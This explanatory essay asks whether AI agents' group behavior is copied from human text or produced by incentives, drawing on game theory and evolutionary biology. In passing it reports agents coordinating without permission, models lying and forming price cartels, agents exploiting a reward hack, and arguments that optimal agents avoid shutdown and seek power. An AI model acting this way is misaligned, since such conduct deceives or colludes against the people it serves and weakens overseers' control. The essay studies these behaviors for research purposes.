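# How to tell whether AI agents' group behavior is copied from humans or produced by incentives

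## Why the same behavior can have two origins

According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in 2026 began leaving each other messages, more than 70,000 in all, and dividing work among themselves. Human teams do much the same, and the models behind these agents had learned from a vast amount of text by and about people who work in teams. But sharing findings also helps when a task is too hard for one worker, and a capable learner could discover that without having read about teams. What evidence would show whether the agents copied human teams or discovered that sharing helped?

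The same question comes up when groups of agents fix prices, settle on conventions, cheat or report cheaters. Imitation is behavior that a model shows because its training text contained examples or descriptions of it. Incentive-driven behavior is behavior that a learner develops because the given rewards favor it, whether or not the learner has seen examples. An incentive here is how an agent's payoff depends on its own and others' actions, and it can be set by a prompt or by a reward in training.

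A similar question arises about people, whose collective behavior could come from human cognition or from the structure of the social systems they live in. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) gives this question as one reason to study groups of language models, which allow more controlled experiments than groups of people do.

### From text to agent

A language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word (a token), comes next. Its first training stage, pretraining, uses a huge collection of web pages, books, code and other text, often trillions of tokens. For a text with tokens $u_0, \dots, u_n$, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that pretraining tries to raise as

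$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $k$ for how many earlier tokens it uses. The sum grows when the model gives a higher probability to the token that the writer really put next. Nothing in it refers to winning a game or finishing a task. A model that has had only this training, a base model, is good at continuing text. If people in its training text tend to ask colleagues for help when they get stuck, the model will give a high probability to a continuation in which a stuck character asks for help.

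Developers then turn the base model into an assistant or agent by post-training. They train it to imitate good answers written by people or a stronger model. They also have people or another model compare answers, and train the model to produce the preferred kind more often. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can give each of the model's several attempts a reward, such as +1 or −1, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In this kind of reward training, the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying examples, and training strengthens whatever raises the score, including methods that nobody demonstrated or wanted.

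An agent acts, observes the result, and adapts. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a current AI agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the prompts, runs the tools, tracks the state of the task, and calls the model again after each step. In a group experiment, the harness usually also determines what each agent can see of the others.

### What it means for a behavior to pay

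In game theory, a player's payoff is the number that player ends up with, and it depends on everyone's choices. Suppose two agents, A and B, work on related tasks and can each share or withhold their findings. Sharing takes the sharer time and helps the other agent. In this table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

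Two agents, A and B, each choose whether to share or withhold. If B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. A therefore does better by withholding, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both withhold and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by sharing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. Mutual withholding is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

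Repeating the game can change which choice earns more. Suppose the agents play another round with probability $\delta$ each time, and each one shares until the other withholds once, then withholds for good. Two agents that follow this rule expect a total of $3/(1-\delta)$ each. An agent that always withholds against a partner following the rule expects $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Sharing does at least as well when $\delta$ is 1/2 or more. At $\delta = 0.9$, the totals are 30 for sharing and 14 for withholding; at $\delta = 0.25$, they are 4 and about 5.3. We therefore can't predict what "incentive-driven" agents will do until we specify the payoffs, including the chance that the agents meet again.

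A result can be hard to interpret because both explanations fit it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward. Mutual defection is an equilibrium in both the single-round and the repeated game, so incentives could explain the result. But imitation could explain it just as well, because introductions to the prisoner's dilemma typically teach mutual defection as the answer.

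An agent doesn't need to work out an equilibrium to behave this way. The economist Garicano (2026), in *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization*, borrows Milton Friedman's example of a billiard player who shoots as if he had solved the equations of motion. Competition selects firms that act as if they maximized profit, and Garicano thinks training selects agents in the same way.

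### Other causes that a test has to exclude

Several other causes can produce the same behavior, and experimenters can easily introduce some of them by accident. The simplest is a rule coded into the experiment. If the harness passes every agent's notes to all the others, the agents will "share" their findings regardless of what they have learned. Instructions can also produce the behavior. When Anthropic had swarms of agents build a computer game, even the baseline prompt told them to form teams, and another version made one agent the chief executive. The teams in that experiment are therefore not evidence that the agents copied humans or responded to incentives.

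A prompt may also assign a persona, such as a loyal colleague or a ruthless trader. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) treats personas and the way a prompt encodes payoffs as design choices that can shape what a whole group does. It starts from the lesson that the outputs of older computer simulations of societies depend on how the modeler represents the situation. A persona does draw on human text, which is where the model learned how a loyal colleague behaves. But if an agent shares under that persona and stops without it, it was following a role that the experimenter chose.

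OpenAI's deliberate training is a plausible origin of its agents' group behavior. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a built-in feature that lets a root agent hand bounded tasks to subagents working in parallel. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI trains its agents to talk to each other. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the company believes subagent training played an important role in making its agents defer to one another.

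Such training may itself use rewards, which makes the distinction between the two origins subtle. If a developer rewards agents for sending messages, whether or not the messages help, then another learner with the same tasks but without that reward would have no reason to send them. The behavior is fully incentive-driven if the developer rewards only solved tasks and the agents come to send messages because doing so helps solve them.

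Sometimes a person is directing the agents. Anderson describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group split work among a system of Claude agents. Someone watching only the agents would have seen the division of labor but not that humans had set it up.

The remaining explanation is chance. A model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can lead to different behavior on different runs. Suppose an experimenter runs the naming game ten times. In this standard test of how conventions form, a group can settle on either of two equally good words for an object. Even if nothing favors either word, eight or more of the runs will end on the same word about 11% of the time. Adding agents to each run doesn't solve this problem, because copies of one model are not independent observations. In one of Anthropic's experiments,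 for example, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

### Why the two explanations overlap

Even with all of those causes excluded, imitation and incentives may both contribute to the behavior, because people respond to incentives too. Garicano compares the OpenAI agents with the workers in *Management and the Worker*, a 1939 book by Roethlisberger and Dickson. The men wired telephone equipment for a piece rate, which should have made each man work as fast as he could, but they had agreed on what counted as a good day's work. A man who went too fast or too slowly might get a punch in the arm, and the men helped each other and swapped jobs so that output stayed steady.

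Garicano uses the comparison to argue that once workers or agents can communicate, they may have more incentive to keep a private agreement than to follow the rules. But writers on management have been retelling the factory study for decades, so a model's training text may well include it, along with many other accounts of workmates who found the same solution to the same problem. A model that reproduces such an agreement from these accounts would be copying behavior that incentives had produced in people.

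Reward training makes the two causes even harder to separate, because it starts from a model that already holds these solutions and can strengthen only what the model tries. If the model shares its findings in one attempt out of 100 before reward training, 10,000 attempts give the training about 100 chances to strengthen sharing. If the model shares in one attempt out of a million, the expected number of chances is 0.01, so the training will almost certainly miss the strategy, however large the reward. In the first case, examples in the text lead the model to try sharing often enough for the reward to make it common. Removing either the examples or the reward could remove the behavior, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributed.

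In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) want to build a research program around this mixture. Most earlier work on groups of learning machines used agents that started with no prior knowledge and adapted to rewards and to each other, whereas language-model agents start with rich expectations about social life. Ferrarotti and colleagues compare the problem to psychology's debate over whether the person or the situation determines what people do, and they argue for studying how the two interact. They also review experiments in which agents with no prior knowledge learned to copy others from reward alone. So an agent that copies a neighbor during a task may be responding to incentives rather than imitating its training text.

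The public facts about the OpenAI agents fit more than one explanation. Forlini reports that outside investigators identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, and that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the hardest 22%. A hard task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one. This looks like agents responding to incentives, but a model that had copied humans would show the same pattern, because people also ask for help mostly when they are stuck. Unintended communication also "rose sharply over the course of training", which suggests that pretraining text does not fully explain the behavior, though the rise could have come from OpenAI's own training in communication.

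Garicano describes how some agents volunteered to end their own runs to gather information for the group. This appeared to bring no benefit to the agents that did it, but at least one reasoned that its own prospects were already near zero, so it would have had little to lose. The behavior might also be a habit from training in which agents shared a reward, or it might come from the many human stories about people who give themselves up for their comrades. Baronchelli, in *AI: the swarm is here*, sees the whole episode as coordination toward the objective that humans had assigned, with shared discoveries and divided labor. That seems right, but it describes the behavior's purpose, which is compatible with either origin.

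### What depends on the answer

A developer may be able to remove an imitated behavior by filtering examples out of the training text, but if incentives produce the behavior, a model that never saw the examples may still learn it wherever it is rewarded. Behavior that incentives produced in one model could also reach later models by imitation. Anderson thinks accounts of the OpenAI incident will almost certainly appear in future training text. Anderson also thinks repeated incidents could strengthen the tendency to form such groups from one generation of models to the next, but does not expect a large effect.

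Changing the rewards is the natural remedy for incentive-driven behavior, and one recent case roughly shows how much a change in training can do. Claude models had lied and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training in business skills and in resistance to hostile agents, and left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the behaviors then disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the deception was gone, as far as the testers could find, but that the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors had. Opus 4.8 may differ from those predecessors in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the omitted training. Still, the cartels that remained must have some other source.

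Payoffs are one possible origin of price-fixing among AI agents. Anthropic put three to eight agents with identical costs into a pricing game and told each to maximize its profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on price floors by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Closing the channel changed neither the gain from high prices nor whatever the model had learned from text about price-fixing, so a developer would need another experiment to find out which of the two to change.

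The origin of a behavior also affects whether to expect it in systems built differently, such as a from-scratch learner, which learns only from reward in its environment, with no human examples. Incentives give reason to expect the behavior there if the payoffs are similar and the learner is capable enough, while imitation does not. In a related distinction, Anderson considers the OpenAI agents' behavior less worrying if subagent training largely explains it than if models pick it up as a general strategy because it helps them succeed. Agents running on an Anthropic model also coordinated without permission in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the behavior is not unique to OpenAI. But the two companies' models have very likely learned from much of the same human text, and Anderson thinks Anthropic is probably doing similar subagent training.

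## How biologists separate shared ancestry from convergence

When two species have the same trait, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor, or each may have evolved it separately because it was useful. Biologists have to work out which happened, and the same difficulty arises with AI agents. Agents built on OpenAI's models and on Anthropic's models have both coordinated without permission. If the models learned from much of the same text, this is weak evidence that the behavior arose separately in each.

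### One pair of wings

The wings of birds and bats are forelimbs with the same bones in the same order: one in the upper arm, two in the forearm, then those of the wrist and fingers. Birds and bats inherited this arrangement from a four-legged ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago. Biologists use the term homology, or shared ancestry, for similarity that comes from a common source.

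The common ancestor of bats and birds did not fly. A bat's wing is skin stretched between very long fingers, while a bird's is a row of feathers along the forearm and a partly fused hand. Flight evolved separately in the two groups. Biologists call this convergence, the evolution of similar traits in separate lineages under similar pressures.

How alike two traits are is a poor guide to whether they came from shared ancestry or convergence. A bat's wing looks more like a bird's wing than a whale's flipper, yet bats are much more closely related to whales than to birds. A trait can also suit an animal's present life so well that it looks like a response to it, even though the trait is much older. Early researchers thought several physiological capacities of the Galápagos marine iguana were adaptations to diving, but they had no measurements from related lizards that don't dive. *Revisiting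 a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* (Huey, Garland and Turelli, 2019) recounts that many of these supposed adaptations turned out to be common across the iguana family. The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents, because a behavior that fits the incentives may also be present in models that never faced them.

### The tree test

To find out which happened, biologists place the trait on a family tree built from other evidence, usually DNA. Suppose eight species form four pairs of closest relatives: A and B, C and D, E and F, G and H. The first two pairs make up one half of the tree and the last two make up the other. Species A, B and E have the trait.

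The next step is to infer which ancestors had the trait. The simplest method, parsimony, is to choose the history with the fewest changes. If the trait appeared once in the ancestor of A and B and once in E, only two changes are needed. If the ancestor of all eight species already had it, the trait must have disappeared three times: in the ancestor of C and D, in F, and in the ancestor of G and H. Parsimony therefore favors the first history, in which the trait has two separate origins among the three species that have it.

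That count can be wrong. If A and B each gained the trait after they split, parsimony still places a single gain in their ancestor. Felsenstein (1985) points out this bias in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*. Simple parsimony also weights gains and losses equally, so it can mislead when a trait is much easier to lose than to gain.

Biologists also need evidence for the evolutionary tree that is independent of the traits they are studying. Felsenstein warned that researchers who have only those traits can probably infer the tree or the relationship between the traits, but not both. Grouping AI models by how similarly they behave, and then using the groups to explain that behavior, would be circular in the same way.

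### Lizards on four islands

The best-known tree test of a whole set of species involved the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Each island has long-legged species that live near the bases of trees and slender, short-legged species that creep along twigs. Others live in the canopy, on the trunk or in the grass. The Harvard zoologist Ernest Williams called these types ecomorphs and thought they had evolved separately on each island. The alternative was that each type evolved once and then spread to the other islands.

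Losos, Jackman and colleagues tested the two explanations in *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards* (1998). They measured 10 to 15 lizards from each of 46 species and found the same types on all four islands, with a few gaps, such as no grass-dwelling species on Jamaica. They then built a family tree from more than 1,400 bases of mitochondrial DNA. If each type had evolved only once, a twig lizard from Cuba should be a close relative of a twig lizard from Jamaica. With two possible exceptions, lizards of the same type on different islands were not close relatives.

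The best tree required at least 17 changes from one type to another. There are six types, so a single origin for each would have required only five or six changes. Losos and colleagues also tested whether trees with fewer than 17 changes could fit the DNA. Trees with 15 or 16 changes fit about as well as the best one, but all trees with fewer than 15 fit significantly worse.

In the interview *Revisiting Losos et al. 1998* (Sridhar, 2020), Losos said that the main conclusions still hold, but that trying to infer the ancestors' types is hopeless. This inference needs traits that change slowly enough for relatives to stay alike, and these traits change too readily. The problem doesn't affect the count of 17, which is the minimum for that tree whatever types the ancestors were.

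The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could replay the tape of life, it would turn out very differently. The four islands look like four replays with the same result. According to Losos, Gould replied that the lizards were too recent and too constrained a case to test his idea, which concerned the origin of animal body plans. His reply is partly persuasive, because all four replays began with an anole and so can't show how a very different animal would have evolved on the same islands.

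History also mattered within each island. The same type evolved more than once on a single island in only two cases, probably because the first species to fill a niche kept others out.

### Why relatives are not independent data points

Counting origins instead of species also avoids the mistake of treating related cases as independent evidence. The anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage and descent in about 350 societies and took the associations he found as evidence that institutions develop in a general sequence. The statistician Francis Galton, in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889), objected that societies may share customs because they borrowed them or descend from the same source. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. If ten societies took a custom from one neighbor, they don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence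 that the custom suits their circumstances.

Felsenstein showed that the same mistake can badly distort comparisons between species. Suppose a researcher uses eight species to test whether brain size rises with body size. An ordinary test treats them as eight independent points, which leaves six degrees of freedom, roughly the amount of independent information for judging the slope. If the species are really four pairs of close relatives, the true figure is closer to two. In Felsenstein's worst case, 40 species belong to two groups of 20 close relatives. The ordinary test finds a significant relationship, even though the data are equivalent to closer to three independent points than 40.

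A tree of four species is enough to show the problem and Felsenstein's remedy. The sizes here are invented and have arbitrary units.

| Species | Body size | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 9 |

Species A and B split two million years ago, and so did species C and D. The lineages leading to the two pairs split 65 million years ago. Across the four species, the correlation between body and brain size is 0.97. But within each pair, the species with the larger body has the smaller brain, so the high correlation comes entirely from the difference between the pairs.

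Felsenstein's solution is to analyze differences, which he called contrasts. The difference between A and B depends only on what happened after they split, and the same is true of C and D. A third contrast compares the average of A and B with the average of C and D. The three contrasts are independent if the traits drift at random and separately on each branch.

Under random drift, the variance of a difference grows in proportion to time. For A and B the variance is 2 + 2 = 4, so we divide their difference by its square root, 2. For the two averages it is 63 + 63 + 1 + 1 = 128, so we divide their difference by about 11.3. The 63s are the lengths of the long branches between the old split and the recent ones. The 1s account for the error in using each average to estimate the pair's ancestor.

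| Comparison | Body difference | Brain difference | Divide by | Scaled body | Scaled brain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | +1 | 2 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| C minus D | −1 | +1 | 2 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| A and B minus C and D | −8 | −8 | 11.3 | −0.71 | −0.71 | +0.50 |

The products add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. The four species seemed to show a strong pattern only because they had inherited their differences from a single old divergence.

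Felsenstein allowed species to count as independent cases only if the trait responds almost instantly to the current environment, so that ancestry leaves no trace. He doubted this happens often, and Huey and colleagues report that most later analyses have found traces of ancestry. By the same reasoning, ten language models with overlapping training text may amount to far fewer than ten independent cases.

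### When ancestral differences fade

Bacteria breed fast enough for researchers to see whether the effect of ancestry shrinks or persists. Travisano, Mongold, Bennett and Lenski (1995), in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*, started with 12 populations of *E. coli* that had evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. They founded three new populations from one clone of each, and all 36 then evolved for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

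In this design, the average change across all the populations measures adaptation. Differences among the three populations from one clone must come from chance, because they had the same founder and conditions. Any further differences between populations from different clones come from history.

Suppose two founders start with fitness 0.8 and 1.0, and their descendants average 1.30 and 1.31. The gap in fitness has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.01. If their cell sizes start at 0.4 and 0.6 and end at 0.6 and 0.8, the cells have grown, but the gap is still 0.2. These numbers are made up. In the real results, populations reached similar fitness regardless of their history, while history and chance had more influence on cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness.

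A standard model of evolution helps explain why. If selection pulls a trait in two lineages toward the same best value, the expected difference between them after time $t$ is

$$D(t) = D_0\, e^{-\alpha t}$$

where $D_0$ is the starting difference and $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull. The difference halves every $\ln 2/\alpha$ units of time. After five units, a trait with a half-life of one unit keeps about 3% of its ancestral difference, and a trait with a half-life of ten units keeps about 71%. Two traits in the same animals, under the same conditions, can therefore give opposite impressions of how much ancestry matters. And once a difference has vanished, no measurement of the final trait alone will reveal where each lineage started.

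The effects of history on fitness do not always disappear, however. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022) reports a larger experiment with four natural strains of *E. coli*. The researchers used the original version of each strain and three versions with different beneficial mutations. They evolved three populations of each of these 16 versions in each of four environments, for a total of 192 populations, over 2,000 generations. Changes in fitness depended on both the strain's long history and the recently added mutation, but only the mutation's effects followed a predictable pattern.

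The four natural strains had probably diverged much further than the 12 clones in the 1995 study, which would explain the different result. Blount (2018) reviews such work in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* and finds that selection becomes less able to produce convergence as lineages accumulate differences.

Similarly, the bodies of Caribbean anoles converged, but part of their behavior did not. Males defend territory by bobbing their heads and extending a colorful throat fan, and these displays last longer on Puerto Rico than on Jamaica. The difference could come from conditions on the islands or from ancestry, since the Jamaican species belong to a western branch of the family tree and the Puerto Rican species to an eastern one. Comparing only two islands couldn't separate these explanations, so *Historical contingency and behavioural divergence in territorial Anolis lizards*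 (Ord, 2012) added lizards from the same two branches on other islands.

Ord fitted three models to headbob duration in 32 species and populations, and scored each on fit, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better, and a gap of less than two means little. The model based on ancestry scored 156.1, the one based on island conditions 164.6, and the one based on random change 166.5. Ancestry explained about 40% of the variation. For the throat fan, with data from only 23 species and populations, the ancestry and random-change models fit about equally well.

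Anoles on both islands keep up their headbob displays for longer in dim light, yet the difference between the two branches remains. An AI agent could likewise change its behavior whenever the payoffs change and still have a starting tendency that comes from human text. Felsenstein's argument also implies a limit to Ord's evidence. The difference between the two branches goes back to one old split, so data from 32 species and populations can show that it lasted but not what caused it.

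### Inherited parts of independent traits

Birds and bats have homologous forelimbs, which evolved convergently into wings. Sometimes traits that evolved separately also develop using genes inherited from a common ancestor. Biologists call this deep homology. For example, a fly's compound eye and a mouse's camera-like eye have very different structures, and biologists think that such eyes evolved largely independently. But related versions of one gene, *Pax6*, help start the development of both. In 1995, Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on the mouse gene in parts of a fruit fly where eyes don't normally grow, and the fly grew extra fly eyes there. Flies and mice inherited the gene from a common ancestor, but it helps start the development of a different kind of eye in each.

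Whether eyes are convergent therefore depends on the level at which we compare them. The same is true of repeated evolution in the laboratory. Blount notes that repeatable outcomes are common when researchers define them broadly, for instance as changes in the same genes, but less common when they count only identical mutations. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found that history affected the viruses' genes but not their outward traits.

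Suppose two AI models both learn to keep prices high. Each might have learned to do this through reward, while the idea of proposing a price floor, and the wording of the proposal, might come from business writing that both were trained on. A researcher who records only prices could call the behavior convergent, and another who reads the messages could call it inherited. Both could be right, because they are describing different parts of the behavior.

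### From species to language models

| Biology | Language models | Agents that share findings |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | Training text | Accounts of colleagues who share what they know |
| Lineage | Model family, linked by shared data, weights or training on another model's outputs | Successive models from one developer |
| Selection | Reward during training | A higher score for solved tasks |
| Trait | Behavior | Posting findings where other agents can read them |

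In these terms, imitation corresponds to homology, and incentive-driven behavior that appears separately in several model families corresponds to convergence. Payoffs that an experimenter states in a prompt change what an existing model does without further training, so they are more like the dim light that leads an anole to prolong its display than like selection.

The comparison with biology is weakest on inheritance. An anole species normally descends from one parent species, so a branching tree describes its history well. A language model inherits from many sources at once, including other models. If a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model, a behavior can pass from one model family to another. On a tree, that transfer would look like a second independent origin, which is the same problem Galton raised about borrowing. Bacteria also exchange genes between lineages,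 so biologists who study them often have to replace the tree with a network.

Training text also describes what other lineages did under other pressures. Lizards inherit no such information, so a young anole on Jamaica knows nothing about how twig lizards live on Cuba. A language model may have been trained on hundreds of explanations of the prisoner's dilemma before it plays its first round, so it can behave in a way that suits incentives neither it nor any earlier model in its family has faced.

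AI researchers have a large advantage over biologists because they can retrain the model their agents descend from. A developer can remove accounts of teamwork from the training text, train the model again under the same rewards, and see whether its agents still share their findings. Bacteriologists come closest to this, since they can thaw a frozen ancestor and add chosen mutations. Losos and colleagues could not repeat several million years of lizard evolution on Jamaica with a different founding lizard.

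## Turning the question into predictions that can fail

Researchers often call the group behavior of AI agents emergent. Van Duijn and colleagues use the word for what agents do when nobody assigns them roles. This definition rules out scripted behavior, but the agents could still be copying humans or responding to incentives. To tell which, a researcher needs a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

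A claim that can fail has to name the behavior, the level at which the researcher describes it, the incentive that might produce it, and the class of examples that might have taught it. For instance, a researcher could predict that an agent will post results other agents can use in a larger share of its runs if sharing raises its own score, and also if its training text included accounts of colleagues helping each other. Either prediction can fail while the other holds. The researcher should also decide beforehand how big a difference would count, say ten percentage points, because almost any two conditions differ a little.

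The level at which we measure behavior matters here, as it did with price-fixing. The number of usable posts might rise and fall with the reward while the number that open with "Hi team" stays the same.

### Function and form

In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated world move around, give or take energy, reproduce, and leave texts that other agents can read. Late in one run, these texts included a "freedom collaboration manifesto" and a warning that "non-compliance will be met with decisive action". They told other agents what to do and threatened those that refused, in the form of a human political document. An agent trained without human text might also learn to direct and threaten others, for example by taking energy from agents that hoard it, but it would have no way to discover the manifesto, which is a human genre.

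Incentives can explain only differences that affect payoffs. If other agents react the same way to a document titled "manifesto" as to one titled "notice 14", the payoffs don't favor either name, and the choice probably comes from the training text. Darwin similarly argued that the traits that matter least to an animal's way of life are often the best guide to its ancestry.

Sometimes, though, the human form itself gives agents an advantage. A call for a "strike" may recruit more agents than an unfamiliar word would, because they learned from human text what a strike involves. A researcher can test this by making the agents use an arbitrary code word instead and seeing whether the group still stops work.

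An agent's behavior can also resemble a human one without serving much of the same purpose. The post *a case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* describes an agent that objected when others used an exploit to sweep through a set of open problems. It filed complaints and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving until integrity was restored. A boycott works by harming someone who notices it. Nobody was monitoring the complaints during the run, and 62 of the 100 agents never learned of the exploit, so this boycott had little chance of changing anything. This is only weak evidence of imitation, because the agent had been told that its complaints would reach the organizers and may have expected a response.

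### The two-by-two design

An experimenter can measure both possible causes by running the agents in four conditions, with the examples present or absent and the incentive on or off. The rates below are invented and give the fraction of runs in which an agent shares its findings.

| | Incentive on | Incentive off |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples present** | 60% | 40% |
| **Examples absent** | 35% | 5% |

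The data effect is the average change from adding the examples. The examples raise the rate by 25 points when the incentive is on (60 − 35) and by 35 points when it is off (40 − 5), so the data effect is 30 points. The incentive effect is the average change from turning on the incentive. Turning it on raises the rate by 20 points with the examples (60 − 40) and by 30 points without them (35 − 5), so the incentive effect is 25 points.

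The interaction measures how much one cause changes the effect of the other:

$$(60 - 35) - (40 - 5) = -10$$

The examples add 10 points less when the incentive is on than when it is off. The rate with both is 60%, but it would be 5 + 35 + 30 = 70% if the two effects added up.

These numbers fit two independent causes, although a negative interaction may suggest that the causes interfere with each other. With neither cause, 95% of runs have no sharing. The examples alone multiply that share by 0.63, to 60%, and the incentive alone multiplies it by 0.68, to 65%. If the causes act independently, the share of runs without sharing when both are present should be 95% × 0.63 × 0.68, or about 41%. That predicts sharing in 59% of runs, and the table shows 60%. The interaction is negative because some runs would have had sharing for either reason, and each of those counts only once.

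The averages also leave out the comparisons that matter most for particular questions. To learn whether agents would share without having seen examples, a researcher should compare 35% with 5%. A developer whose agents share in 60% of runs could reduce the rate to 35% by removing the examples or to 40% by removing the incentive, but neither step alone would come close to eliminating the behavior.

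We would expect a large positive interaction if reward training can strengthen only behavior the model already tries, and the examples lead it to try that behavior. For instance, if the rates were 60% with both causes, 10% with examples only, and 5% in the other two conditions, the interaction would be +50 percentage points.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), rewarding models for wrong answers in a narrow area made them behave badly more generally. A reward is a single number and carries little information about how to misbehave, so the paper suggests that the training may have drawn on a representation already in the model. The effect was also stronger in models without safety training, so it depended on the starting model. However, the experiment didn't remove any pretraining text, so it can't show that human examples created that representation.

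The interaction is harder to measure than the data effect or the incentive effect. With 100 independent runs in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points for each effect but about 17 points for the interaction, so an interaction of −10 points would be indistinguishable from zero. Detecting it would take about 290 runs per condition. Even then, you can't tell from runs of one trained model how much the result would change if the developer retrained it.

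The experimenter also has to choose how to supply the examples. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used 49,152 synthetic documents. The researchers continued pretraining base models on 46,695 of them and kept the rest for validation. They then removed examples containing reward-hacking terms from the data for the next stage of training, so that this stage wouldn't also teach the behavior.

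An easier method is to put the examples in the prompt. In an auction experiment, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) gave models 30 rounds of human decisions and asked them to complete the next 30. The models' reserve prices, the lowest prices at which a seller will sell, became more varied and closer to the human ones, even when the prompt also included guidance from the theory of optimal auctions. This shows that models can copy human choices they are given in the prompt, but not that their usual behavior comes from people in their training text.

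Removing the incentive requires equal care. For sharing, the experimenter could give agents unrelated tasks, so that one agent's findings can't help another, and leave the message board and instructions unchanged. Removing the board would make sharing impossible, so the result wouldn't show why agents share.

An experiment can vary several factors and still leave open whether a behavior was copied from humans or produced by incentives. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (aleximas) describes 3,680 sessions with three models. The researchers varied the workload, the pay, the manager's tone and the threat of replacement, in every combination. Agents whose manager repeatedly rejected adequate work expressed less faith in the system, by about 2% to 5% of the scale. Pay and treatment made no big difference. "Unionize" was among the words that most distinguished these agents' writing from that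 of agents with light work.

The researchers suggest that the agents adopted the persona of people who do such work. That seems plausible, since the agents had nothing obvious to gain from criticizing the system. But all three models had learned from human text, so the study had no comparison group without human examples to copy. It also measured only what the agents wrote, since none of them had a chance to organize a union.

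### What "any optimizer would do it" requires

People sometimes explain a behavior by claiming that any optimizer, meaning any system that is good at reaching its goals, would do it. This is a much stronger claim than saying the behavior is useful in one experiment. For the claim to be true, the behavior would have to be useful for many different goals and better than the available alternatives, and different kinds of learners would have to be able to find it.

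The best-known argument of this type concerns instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that some things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. An agent whose goal is to fetch coffee and one whose goal is to prove theorems both fail if someone switches them off. So intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals.

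Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims in this argument, that power would help an agent reach its goals and that the agent will pursue power. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The second claim therefore needs evidence about everything else the agent values.

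Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. The next state depends on the current state, the agent's action and sometimes chance, and each state carries a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward.

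*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, and going right is optimal in the other four. With 99 ways to survive and one way to die, survival would be optimal in 99% of the orders, if all the values differ.

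Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, so that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Suppose also that the agent's other worthwhile long-run outcomes involve different states from these two sets. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favor the larger set as favor the smaller. Because shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, most shufflings favor avoiding it.

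They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from $s$ under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in $s$, averages over many reward functions, and rescales the result so it stays finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random draws.

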